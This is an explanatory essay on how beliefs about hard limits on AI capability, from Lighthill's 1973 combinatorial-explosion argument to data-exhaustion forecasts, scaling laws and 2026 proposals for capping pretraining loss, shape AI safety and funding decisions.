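# How beliefs about hard limits on AI capability shape safety and governance choices

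## What a claim of a hard limit says, and how it reaches a decision

Anyone who makes rules for artificial intelligence (AI), or decides how carefully to test it, needs some view of how capable it will become. They may base that view on an argument that AI cannot improve past some limit, because developers will run out of text to train on, because a system that learns from people cannot do better than people, or because physics forbids much more computation. If the limit is low enough, some precautions seem like a waste of money.

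A hard limit is a level of ability that AI, or a stated kind of AI, cannot pass however much effort people put in. A limit claim is an assertion that a hard limit exists at or below a stated level. Governments and AI companies have relied on such claims since at least the 1970s. They have also acted on the opposite belief, that no hard limit lies between present systems and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Most arguments on either side concern one ingredient in making a model.

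### How developers make a current model

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, programs that take in and produce text, including computer code. A developer trains such a model in two stages, and each use of the model then requires further computation.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The training program shows it a passage, compares its guess about the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the next guess slightly more accurate. This takes very large amounts of data and computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and puts the computing cost of training a leading model at about $500 million.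 Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Researchers grade this stage by pretraining loss, the average error of the model's predictions. For each word they take the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next, and they average the negative logarithm of those probabilities. Another name for the result is log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2: it would be as unsure as a person calling a coin toss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the stage that follows. (Kaplan is chief science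 officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

That later stage is mostly reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for results instead of for matching examples. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, an automatic checker or a human judge scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The scarce inputs are problems with checkable answers, human judgement where no automatic check exists, and compute for all the attempts. Developers have increased that compute quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* links the shift to a stall in the growth of pretraining runs: OpenAI increased pretraining compute tenfold once more for GPT-4.5 and soon retired the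 model.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning draw on the same supply of chips, and neither simply replaces the other. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways of splitting a fixed compute budget between them. With a small budget, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because reinforcement learning does little for a model that starts out weak. As the budget for a model of 20 million parameters grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%. In larger models, when the test was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, additional reinforcement learning hardly helped and sometimes hurt, and more pretraining could be a better use of compute.

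A model also uses computation each time it answers a question. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and longer working often gives better answers on hard problems but uses more chips and electricity. Part of what a model can do therefore depends on how much its user will pay. This matters for claims about limits because it means a model has no single level of ability.

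Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. It spreads capabilities to developers with much less money, but it cannot directly raise the highest level of capability anyone has reached, because it needs the stronger model first.

Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023 (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Most of the compute spending goes to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Some of that research aims to improve algorithmic efficiency, so that a developer needs less training compute to reach a given ability.

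### Hard limits, bottlenecks, plateaus and imposed limits

Computer science has some real hard limits. Any program that sorts a list purely by comparing two items at a time needs, in the worst case, at least about 18.5 million comparisons for a million items. This limit is proven, but only for programs of that kind. A program that sorts numbers by reading their digits makes no comparisons, so the limit doesn't apply to it. Many claims about AI's limits likewise cover only certain kinds of system, and people tend to leave out that condition when they repeat them.

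A bottleneck is a scarce input that slows progress without fixing a final level. If a data centre waits two years for a connection to the electricity grid, its owner trains the model two years late, but the delay doesn't make the model worse. Bottlenecks are often called hard limits. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a forecast that the compute behind the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting "hard limits" in energy, chips or data. Energy and chips are bottlenecks by this definition, and so is data, unless one accepts that the stock of human writing is both finite and irreplaceable.

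A plateau is a period in which measured progress slows or stops, whatever the cause. The same publication gives the example of passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Concorde later carried passengers at twice the speed of sound before airlines gave it up, so physics did not cause the plateau. In AI, the cause may be the test itself. Scores on MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam for language models, rose slowly from 86.4% in 2023 to 90.2% in 2025, and then companies stopped reporting them. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

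A plateau can also end. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. These figures come from one company and one set of test material, drawn from its own code. Still, someone looking at the chart in 2025 could easily have concluded from the shallow slope that log-perplexity was nearing a floor.

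An imposed limit is a cap on AI capability or its inputs that people choose and enforce. It differs from a hard limit as a speed limit differs from a car's top speed. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an imposed limit under which developers would agree on levels of pretraining loss and other measures, and would not pass each level until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead restrict the share of compute that goes to making models more capable, in their example from 66% to 20%. Both proposals assume that capability would otherwise keep rising. A compute threshold is milder than either because developers may exceed a set amount of training compute if they accept extra legal duties.

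### Four steps from claim to decision

A statement about data or chips has to pass through four steps before it can support a minister's decision.

1. An input or a method has a bound.
2. Therefore the ability of AI that relies on it has a bound.
3. That bound lies below the level of ability that matters for harm.
4. Therefore someone can drop a precaution, delay it, or redirect the effort elsewhere.

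The phrase "an input or a method" covers two different worries. *Beyond the AI hype*, a primer for policymakers from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), separates concern about data, chips and electricity from the deeper suspicion that large language models are the wrong design and will stop improving however much their makers spend.

In an invented example, an energy regulator must decide whether to make power companies replace the ageing control software in their substations, which would take six years. Its adviser argues that AI models learn to break into such software from published reports of its flaws, and that they have already trained on all 4,000 reports that exist. The adviser concludes that models will never find any other flaws and, because power companies have repaired the published ones, that an attacker using such a model will fail. The regulator therefore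 postpones the replacement for five years.

The adviser may be right about the 4,000 reports but wrong about what follows from that. A developer could build a simulated substation and reward a model for every successful break-in, which would require no reports. Real models have also improved through this kind of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on compute doesn't fix capability either, because algorithms become more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives estimates of a two- to sixfold improvement a year. If that continued for five years, a fixed compute budget would achieve what takes roughly 32 to 7,800 times as much compute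 today.

A method can still have a real ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves as its reinforcement learning continues. The curve flattens at a success rate, A, that the developer can't exceed by adding compute. Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted the later part, which is about the strongest evidence for a ceiling in this field. But A applies to one training recipe on one kind of problem, and a developer who wants a higher ceiling can change the recipe.

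Suppose the adviser is also right about ability, and models will never go beyond the published flaws. The regulator still has a problem if half the substations run unpatched software. How much ability an attacker needs depends on the defences, so it cannot be worked out from research on AI. The level of ability that matters is often low. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk. Its example is a model that helps people with only basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. A proof that AI could never outdo the best biologists would not rule out that risk. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) makes the same point from the sceptical side, arguing that AI far short of superintelligence can already make disinformation easier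 to produce and could widen inequality. Harm can also grow without any improvement in the best model, if distillation gives many more people access to an ability.

Finally, even if AI poses no threat to the substations, postponing the work may be a mistake, because new software would also keep out skilled human intruders. And if the adviser's claim is disproved in the fourth year, the country will have six years of work ahead of it and no protection in the meantime. The regulator could instead have ordered the designs and signed the contracts, then begun installation once a model broke into a replica substation. Policy writers call this an if-then commitment, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, notes that it suits people with quite different beliefs about AI progress. However, it requires tests that detect the ability in time.

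If the adviser is 80% sure of each of the four steps, given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. The steps also require different expertise. A machine-learning researcher can judge how a shortage of reports affects a model, but an engineer has to assess the condition of the substations. Similarly, a developer that omits a safeguard on the grounds that its model is too weak to do damage needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A claim of a limit is only the beginning of that argument.

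### Claims that no limit exists

People who deny that there is a limit reason through similar steps to the opposite conclusion. They argue that inputs will keep growing, so ability will pass some dangerous level, so governments must act now, or a company must get there before its rivals. In 2023 O'Shaughnessy saw this reasoning in the British plan for a summit on AI "safety" and in the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with developers, which applied only to models more powerful than any then in use. O'Shaughnessy feared that it might also push the United States into harsher restrictions on chip exports to China than the benefits could justify. These decisions have drawbacks, and a forecast of unbroken progress needs evidence as much as a forecast of a halt does.

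O'Shaughnessy's own technical doubts have held up only in part. The essay warned that the trend of better models from more data and computing power might not last, and the growth of pretraining runs did falter. Capability kept rising anyway, first through reinforcement learning and then, in 2026, also with the sharp fall in pretraining loss. CFG had described this general pattern, in which each method follows an S-curve and what critics take for a fundamental limit may be the flat top of one curve before the next begins. The record since then supports that reading. But the same argument could explain away any plateau, including a final one, so as a general argument it proves less than it seems to. CFG concedes that the newer methods may have limits of their own.

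The boldest denials that AI has a hard limit rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces more capable AI. If that process sustains itself, a shortage of human researchers would stop mattering, though a shortage of chips might still matter. As with claims that a limit exists, people easily go too far, in this case from "nobody has found a limit" to the much stronger "there is none".

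### The choice of cases

The nine cases below run from a 1973 review of British AI research to late-2026 proposals for capping AI capability. In each case, a claim that a limit exists, or a denial of one, came with a technical argument that outsiders can examine and became part of the reasoning of a government or laboratory. Depending on the case, the supposed limit comes from the supply of an input, the method of learning, the task itself, or the laws of physics. The outcomes of the most recent cases are still partly open.

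Cases picked in this way cannot show how often limit claims turn out to be right, because failed claims are easier to find. A government that acts on a claim that later fails leaves behind far more documents, critics and embarrassed participants than one that saves money by acting on a sound claim.

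## The Lighthill report of 1973 and the cut in British AI research

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of scientific research in British universities, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, also wanted expensive American computers. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked an outsider, James Lighthill, to assess the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics, famous for his work on fluids. He spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished a 22-page survey in July 1972. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called it a layman's "highly personal view".

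### Three categories of research

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, advanced automation, was work on machines for particular jobs, such as reading print or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B lay between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered machines that copied a human skill, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job.

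Lighthill thought category B deserved funding only if it supplied ideas to the other two, and he concluded that it did not. Categories A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. But A had more in common with engineering, and C with psychology and neurobiology, than either had with the other. Since category B was not connecting them, he saw little reason to treat AI as a single field, and he expected it to split up over the next 25 years.

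Most of the survey is about purposes and results, with much less on the technical argument. Speaking "as a mathematician", Lighthill said that one general cause of the field's disappointments was that researchers had not faced up to the combinatorial explosion.

### Combinatorial explosion

Suppose a chess player always has 30 legal moves. A program that looks two moves ahead, one by each player, must examine 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play. Four moves ahead there are 30⁴, or 810,000, and eight moves ahead 30⁸, or about 656 billion. In general, *n* options at each of *r* steps give *n*ʳ lines.

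At 1,000 lines a second, a computer would finish the four-move search in under 14 minutes, but the eight-move search would take almost 21 years. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two moves further ahead in the same time. Lighthill made this point about theorem-proving programs, where the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out any gain in computer power. The same problem arises in language, where a ten-word sentence has 59,049 possible readings if each word has three possible meanings.

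Lighthill knew that programs could avoid much of this searching with heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look. He objected that these rules came from human experience, so any intelligence was the programmer's, and that they worked only within a narrow subject. His best example was a program by Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it, but noted that even this tiny subject needed a large computer and that the conversation was slow. He expected the explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

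Lighthill was just as doubtful about learning. He thought a machine might learn to recognise spoken words from examples, but only with a very small vocabulary, such as the ten digits.

Lighthill reported a general view among people who had studied this work that no program would combine broad learning with a large store of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century, and he declined to speculate about anything later. He was therefore mostly forecasting for a limited period. He claimed a hard limit only in places, as when he suggested that software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself.

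### The replies

The SRC published the survey in early 1973 with four comments, all of which are in Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*. Two commentators largely agreed with Lighthill: Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh and valued AI mainly as a way to understand the human mind.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, found only one serious argument against category B in Lighthill's survey, the combinatorial explosion. He replied that AI researchers had known about it for years and had developed heuristics because of it. Nobody could yet tell how well heuristics would work with a large store of knowledge, so he called Lighthill's pessimism "almost an act of faith". He admitted that no one knew how to make a program invent its own heuristics, but he saw no proof that it was impossible, and he thought progress was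 speeding up.

Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, had the most to lose. He complained that Lighthill had read the work of the leading American researchers without asking for their opinions. He also thought "building robots" was a poor name for category B, because a robot was test equipment, like a wind tunnel in the study of flight. In his view, a general theory of intelligence, still at a primitive stage, joined the two sides of the field.

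In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) agreed that the combinatorial explosion was the AI researcher's "natural enemy" and described almost the entire craft as a way of fighting it. One of his examples was McCarthy's puzzle, which asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. A program that tries one arrangement after another faces an enormous search. But each domino covers one black square and one white, and the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The task is therefore impossible, and a program that can use this fact does not need to search at all.

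Michie also answered the complaint that all the intelligence came from the programmer, pointing out that Arthur Samuel had written a program that learned to play draughts far better than Samuel did.

John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the founders of AI, argued in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill's three categories left out the subject's main aim, the study of problem solving itself, whether the solver is an animal, a person or a machine. Lighthill had attributed a chess program's skill to the formula that scores each position. McCarthy pointed out that experiments had shown programs usually lost because they had failed to examine the right line of play, so the choice of what to search mattered more. He conceded that some colleagues had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics.

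In June 1973 the BBC televised a debate, filmed at the Royal Institution in London, titled *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had earlier worked with Michie at Edinburgh. In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy objected that 25 years was too short a time to declare the field a failure. He also compared research on chess to geneticists' research on fruit flies, which are more convenient to study than elephants.

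### Where the argument held and where it failed

Lighthill was right that exhaustive search does not scale. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, examining all 656 billion lines of an eight-move search would take 55 minutes each turn. Deep Blue looked further ahead than eight moves in a few minutes because it skipped most of the lines.

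Alpha-beta pruning, one way of skipping lines of play, was already on the list of achievements that Michie gave the SRC. Once a program has found one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it can ignore the other replies to that move and still get the same answer as a full search. If the program tries the best moves first, looking eight moves ahead takes about 1.6 million lines instead of 656 billion. The number of lines still grows exponentially with depth, so pruning only delays the combinatorial explosion.

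Learning gets round the combinatorial explosion in a different way. A program with 100 adjustable numbers, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to test. Modern training instead keeps adjusting all 100 numbers slightly in whichever directions reduce the program's errors. This may not find the best combination, but a speech recogniser only needs a good one. Phones now take dictation on any subject, with vocabularies far larger than ten digits. They also read handwriting, which Lighthill had described as apparently "completely out of reach".

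The combinatorial explosion is therefore a hard limit only for programs that must check every possibility, much as the sorting limit applies only to programs that compare items two at a time. Lighthill was wrong to extend it to learning and to every other method that might cover a wide subject. In 1973 nobody could have shown him a learning program that worked on that scale, so Sutherland gave the better answer when he replied that it was too early to know.

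Lighthill's view held up quite well as a forecast for the century, though. By 2000 nobody had built the general learning system he doubted. The optimists did worse. Respected scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would be much stronger by 1978, and lost when the master David Levy beat the best of them that year.

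### How far the argument caused the cuts

In *Brain boxes*, Royal Society archivist Bushell (2025) writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly because of Lighthill's survey. Chilton Computing describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and at the SRC, which lasted almost a decade. Neither source says how large the cut was, and some research continued throughout.

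Jon Agar, a historian of science at University College London, studied the papers that Lighthill and Michie left behind. His *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the SRC gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although it presented the survey as independent. This complicates the usual account, in which Lighthill's criticisms caused the cut in British AI research. Bushell calls the steer "quite a strong" one and connects it with worries about the price of American computers.

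Agar also traces the attack on category B to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. The survey supports this reading. By Lighthill's account, the combinatorial explosion had defeated theorem provers and held back speech recognition, both of which belonged to category A. Yet he still saw promise in category A, which, unlike B, had users outside AI. If the explosion had been his main reason for attacking B, he should have been about as gloomy about A.

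The SRC had also heard from a panel of computing professionals, reporting to one of its committees, that recommended special encouragement for research on machine intelligence. Lighthill's survey made no costed recommendations, so the council had to decide for itself how much to cut and where.

It also had reasons for caution that were unrelated to mathematics. The Edinburgh department was quarrelling so badly over administration and access to computers that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of it. Even Sutherland, who wanted more support for basic AI, thought much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories and advised against spending a large sum, such as £1 million, straight away.

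On this evidence, the argument about combinatorial explosion probably did more to justify the SRC's decision than to cause it, though no one can say what the SRC would have done without Lighthill's survey. Officials who already lean towards a policy can find a claim about AI's limits convenient, as the White House did with an apparent slowdown in AI after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. But the survey surely had some effect. An eminent mathematician had given sceptics a respectable reason to avoid the whole field, which may help to explain why the loss of confidence lasted so long.

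### The return of funding

Britain's next attempt at a large AI research effort began in September 1982, when researchers met to review "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that relied on detailed knowledge of a particular subject. The SRC, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, accepted the review's findings, and the work became part of the Alvey Programme, a national computing research programme that started in 1983. Japan had recently announced an ambitious computing project, and the British government did not want to fall behind.

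Funding returned although nobody had shown that a general-purpose program could overcome the combinatorial explosion. The new programme favoured the kind of system that Lighthill had said worked. He had praised DENDRAL, an American program that identified chemicals from laboratory measurements, because its makers had built so much knowledge of chemistry into it.

Some people in the debate later changed their positions, although the arguments had changed less. In October 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, co-wrote a paper recommending a significant upgrade of AI staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Lighthill stood by his report. In a letter that November, which Agar quotes, he maintained that it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", partly because Michie had "moved to the sidelines". Four years later he told an interviewer that AI had developed very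 much as he had forecast.

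## The forecast that training data would run out

By 2022, learning from examples dominated AI research, though Lighthill had expected it to work only with tiny vocabularies. Its use in language models led to a new argument that AI progress would hit a limit. The models learn from human writing, each generation had been trained on several times as much text as the one before, and people write only so much. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated when demand for text would exceed supply. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

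In their first version, they concluded that developers would probably use up high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and the better parts of the web, before 2026. They expected low-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050. Their 2024 revision gave a single range for all public human-written text, 2026 to 2032, with a median of 2028.

### How the forecast works

The revision measures text in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes, each equal to about 0.8 of an English word. It estimates that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so these central estimates give a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion, but the true number could plausibly be between 130 trillion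 and 2,100 trillion.

Much of the web is junk or duplication, and Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without making their models worse. But developers can train on the same text more than once, which the researchers estimated was equivalent to having three to five times as much text. These two corrections nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

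The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate 15 trillion becomes 400 trillion in under four years. (The published forecast blends this trend with a second projection, from the growth of training compute, which slows down after 2030.)

Because demand for training data grows so quickly, the date it runs out depends little on the size of the stock. If the web held ten times as much usable text as the forecasters thought, developers would gain only about 2.6 years. Adding private messages and closed social media would delay the date by about a year and a half, but the forecasters call this a grave violation of privacy. They also estimated that ten million people paid to type eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

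The forecast dates moved later between 2022 and 2024 because of two findings about training. The 2022 forecast had counted only a limited pool of curated writing and good web pages as high quality. Penedo and colleagues (2023) then showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections. Epoch AI said that this raised its estimate of high-quality text fivefold, and that new evidence on repetition raised it by a further factor of two to five. A stock 10 to 25 times as large lasts 2.6 to 3.7 years longer if data use grows at the old rate, which accounts for most of the shift in the central date from 2024 to 2028. The estimate rose without anyone finding new text, because the "stock of data" depends partly on how well developers can use what they have.

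The forecasters themselves predicted a bottleneck rather than a hard limit. They thought that public human text could not sustain the growth of language models beyond the 2020s, but that developers would probably get past the shortage with other data and more efficient methods.

### What more text is worth

A formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law explains why developers wanted so much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted a curve to their losses:

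L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The term A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on too little text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E, fitted at 1.69, is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. It is above zero because writing is partly unpredictable, as when a novelist names a new character.

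If D grows twentyfold, the data term, B/D⁰·²⁸, is divided by 20⁰·²⁸, or 2.31, so it falls by 57%. Going from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, most of the estimated stock, would cut the term from 0.084 to 0.036. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the total loss would fall from 1.82 to 1.77, a drop of less than 3%. By this formula, training on the text that developers had not yet used would have lowered the loss only slightly.

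These numbers are less certain than they look. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from one of the original charts and refitted the curve. They got 0.37 for b, which makes the data term fall by two thirds instead of 57%, and 1.82 for E, the supposed floor. Refitting alone therefore raised the floor by 0.13, more than twice the gain from the twentyfold increase in text.

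The same research shows how much text a given compute budget requires. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C of about 6ND. The best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, or N = D/20, which gives D = √(20C/6). A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires only ten times as much text. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires about 18 trillion tokens, and the 400 trillion in the effective stock would suffice for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that departing from the formula in this way by a factor of five would bring the shortage forward by a year.

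### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

Language models can keep getting better even when their loss is close to E, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or don't matter. For example, a 10,000-token passage from a mathematics textbook might include one token that is the answer to a hard problem. If a model raises the probability it gives to that token from 1% to 90%, its average loss over the passage falls by 0.00045. The model has gone from almost never solving the problem to nearly always solving it, but the change would be too small to see on a chart of the loss.

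Small gains also compound over long tasks. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its steps will finish a 500-step job less than 1% of the time. If it cuts the rate of mistakes to 0.1%, it will finish 61% of the time.

Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Ivanov measured this effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of those models, where loss could also fall. The margin of error is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov doubts whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. Still, if loss were a ceiling on ability, the figure should have been close to zero.

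### Ways round the shortage

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with different amounts of repetition. One model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 44 billion tokens four times, had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained once on 178 billion fresh tokens. Returns diminish with further repetition. In their fitted formula, four passes are worth about as much as 3.7 times the original amount of fresh text, 16 passes about 10.6 times, 40 passes about 15 times, and unlimited passes no more than about 16 times. This is a real ceiling, but only on what repetition can do with the training methods they used.

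Models can also write their own training text, known as synthetic data. Such text is plentiful, as OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024. The dispute is about whether training on it improves models.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the output of the first, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this degradation "model collapse". It happens because rare material can be lost by chance in each generation. For example, if a fact appears in one document out of 1,000, and a model generates 1,000 new documents with the fact appearing at the same rate on average, there is a 37% chance that none of them will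 contain it. The next model then cannot learn the fact or pass it on. Over many generations, common material replaces the unusual material.

In that experiment each generation's text mostly replaced what came before. When the researchers kept even 10% of the original articles, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that real developers would add synthetic text to their human text rather than replace it. They calculated how the error grows in a simple statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, reaching 100 times the original after 100 generations. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

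*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob and colleagues, showed in theory that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from helping, if the synthetic data differs systematically from real data and nobody filters it out. The usefulness of synthetic data therefore depends on how well developers can tell good synthetic text from bad. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang and colleagues, suggests that a careful mixture can help quite a lot. On large data budgets, training on one third model-rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than training on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster.

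Synthetic training data is easiest to select when a program can check the answers. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system, learned from 100 million geometry problems that a computer had generated and solved, without any human solutions. It then solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues cited such results as grounds for optimism, but said it was unclear whether they would extend to subjects where answers are harder to check.

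Reinforcement learning takes this further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported on R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning without any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This shows how much a model can improve after it has been trained on text, though it hardly shows that human text is dispensable, because R1-Zero started from a model trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens.

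### The "wall" of November 2024

On 9 November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. The Information gave a shortage of good text as one reason. Bloomberg then reported that Google and Anthropic had also had disappointing results. Both reports relied largely on unnamed people familiar with the companies' work. Commentators soon said that AI had hit a wall.

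The same week, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who had left to start a rival. He said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off and that researchers were again looking for the next idea. In December he told a large AI conference in Vancouver that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end", because computing power kept growing but "we have but one internet". He compared data to a fossil fuel. But he also named synthetic data and longer computation when answering as possible successors, and said that superintelligence would come eventually.

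Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports by posting "there is no wall". He had a commercial reason to say so, much as Sutskever had a reason to say that the field needed new ideas. The two statements are compatible, because Sutskever was talking about a method and Altman about AI as a whole. Five weeks after the post, OpenAI announced o3, which got much of its ability from reinforcement learning. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, the large and expensive model that it soon retired.

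Many headlines lost this distinction, and policy writers such as those at CFG had to restore it. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that shifting compute from pretraining to answering questions would undermine laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute. On this view, slower pretraining was a reason to change the rules rather than to become complacent. Three Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor, thought it premature to declare scaling dead. In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), they pointed out that industry insiders had abruptly switched from one confident story to another, and advised putting less weight on insiders' predictions. They added that better models were only weakly linked to AI's usefulness in the world.

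In March 2025 OpenAI used the scarcity of text to argue for keeping the right to train on copyrighted works, telling the White House that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if American developers lost that right while Chinese ones could train on anything. This implies that human writing has no good substitute, though Altman had denied four months earlier that there was a wall. A shortage that rivals don't share can hurt a company without being a hard limit, but OpenAI would have had less reason to ask for help if it believed synthetic data could easily fill the gap. The administration's AI plan, published that July, did not address copyright.

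The clearest response to the slowdown came from developers, who used more of their computing power for reinforcement learning. Progress in capability sped up, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to roughly the arrival of reasoning models. The group's further analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found faster progress on three of four measures. The exception was an index of unusual programming problems in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work, which may be why progress there did not speed up.

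### OpenAI's loss figures

For two years outsiders had little evidence except leaks and the models themselves. Then, on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published the loss figures that Cotra and Denain later analysed, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had kept the test code out of the training data for all of them. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors, but thought that developers urgently needed shared measures of progress.

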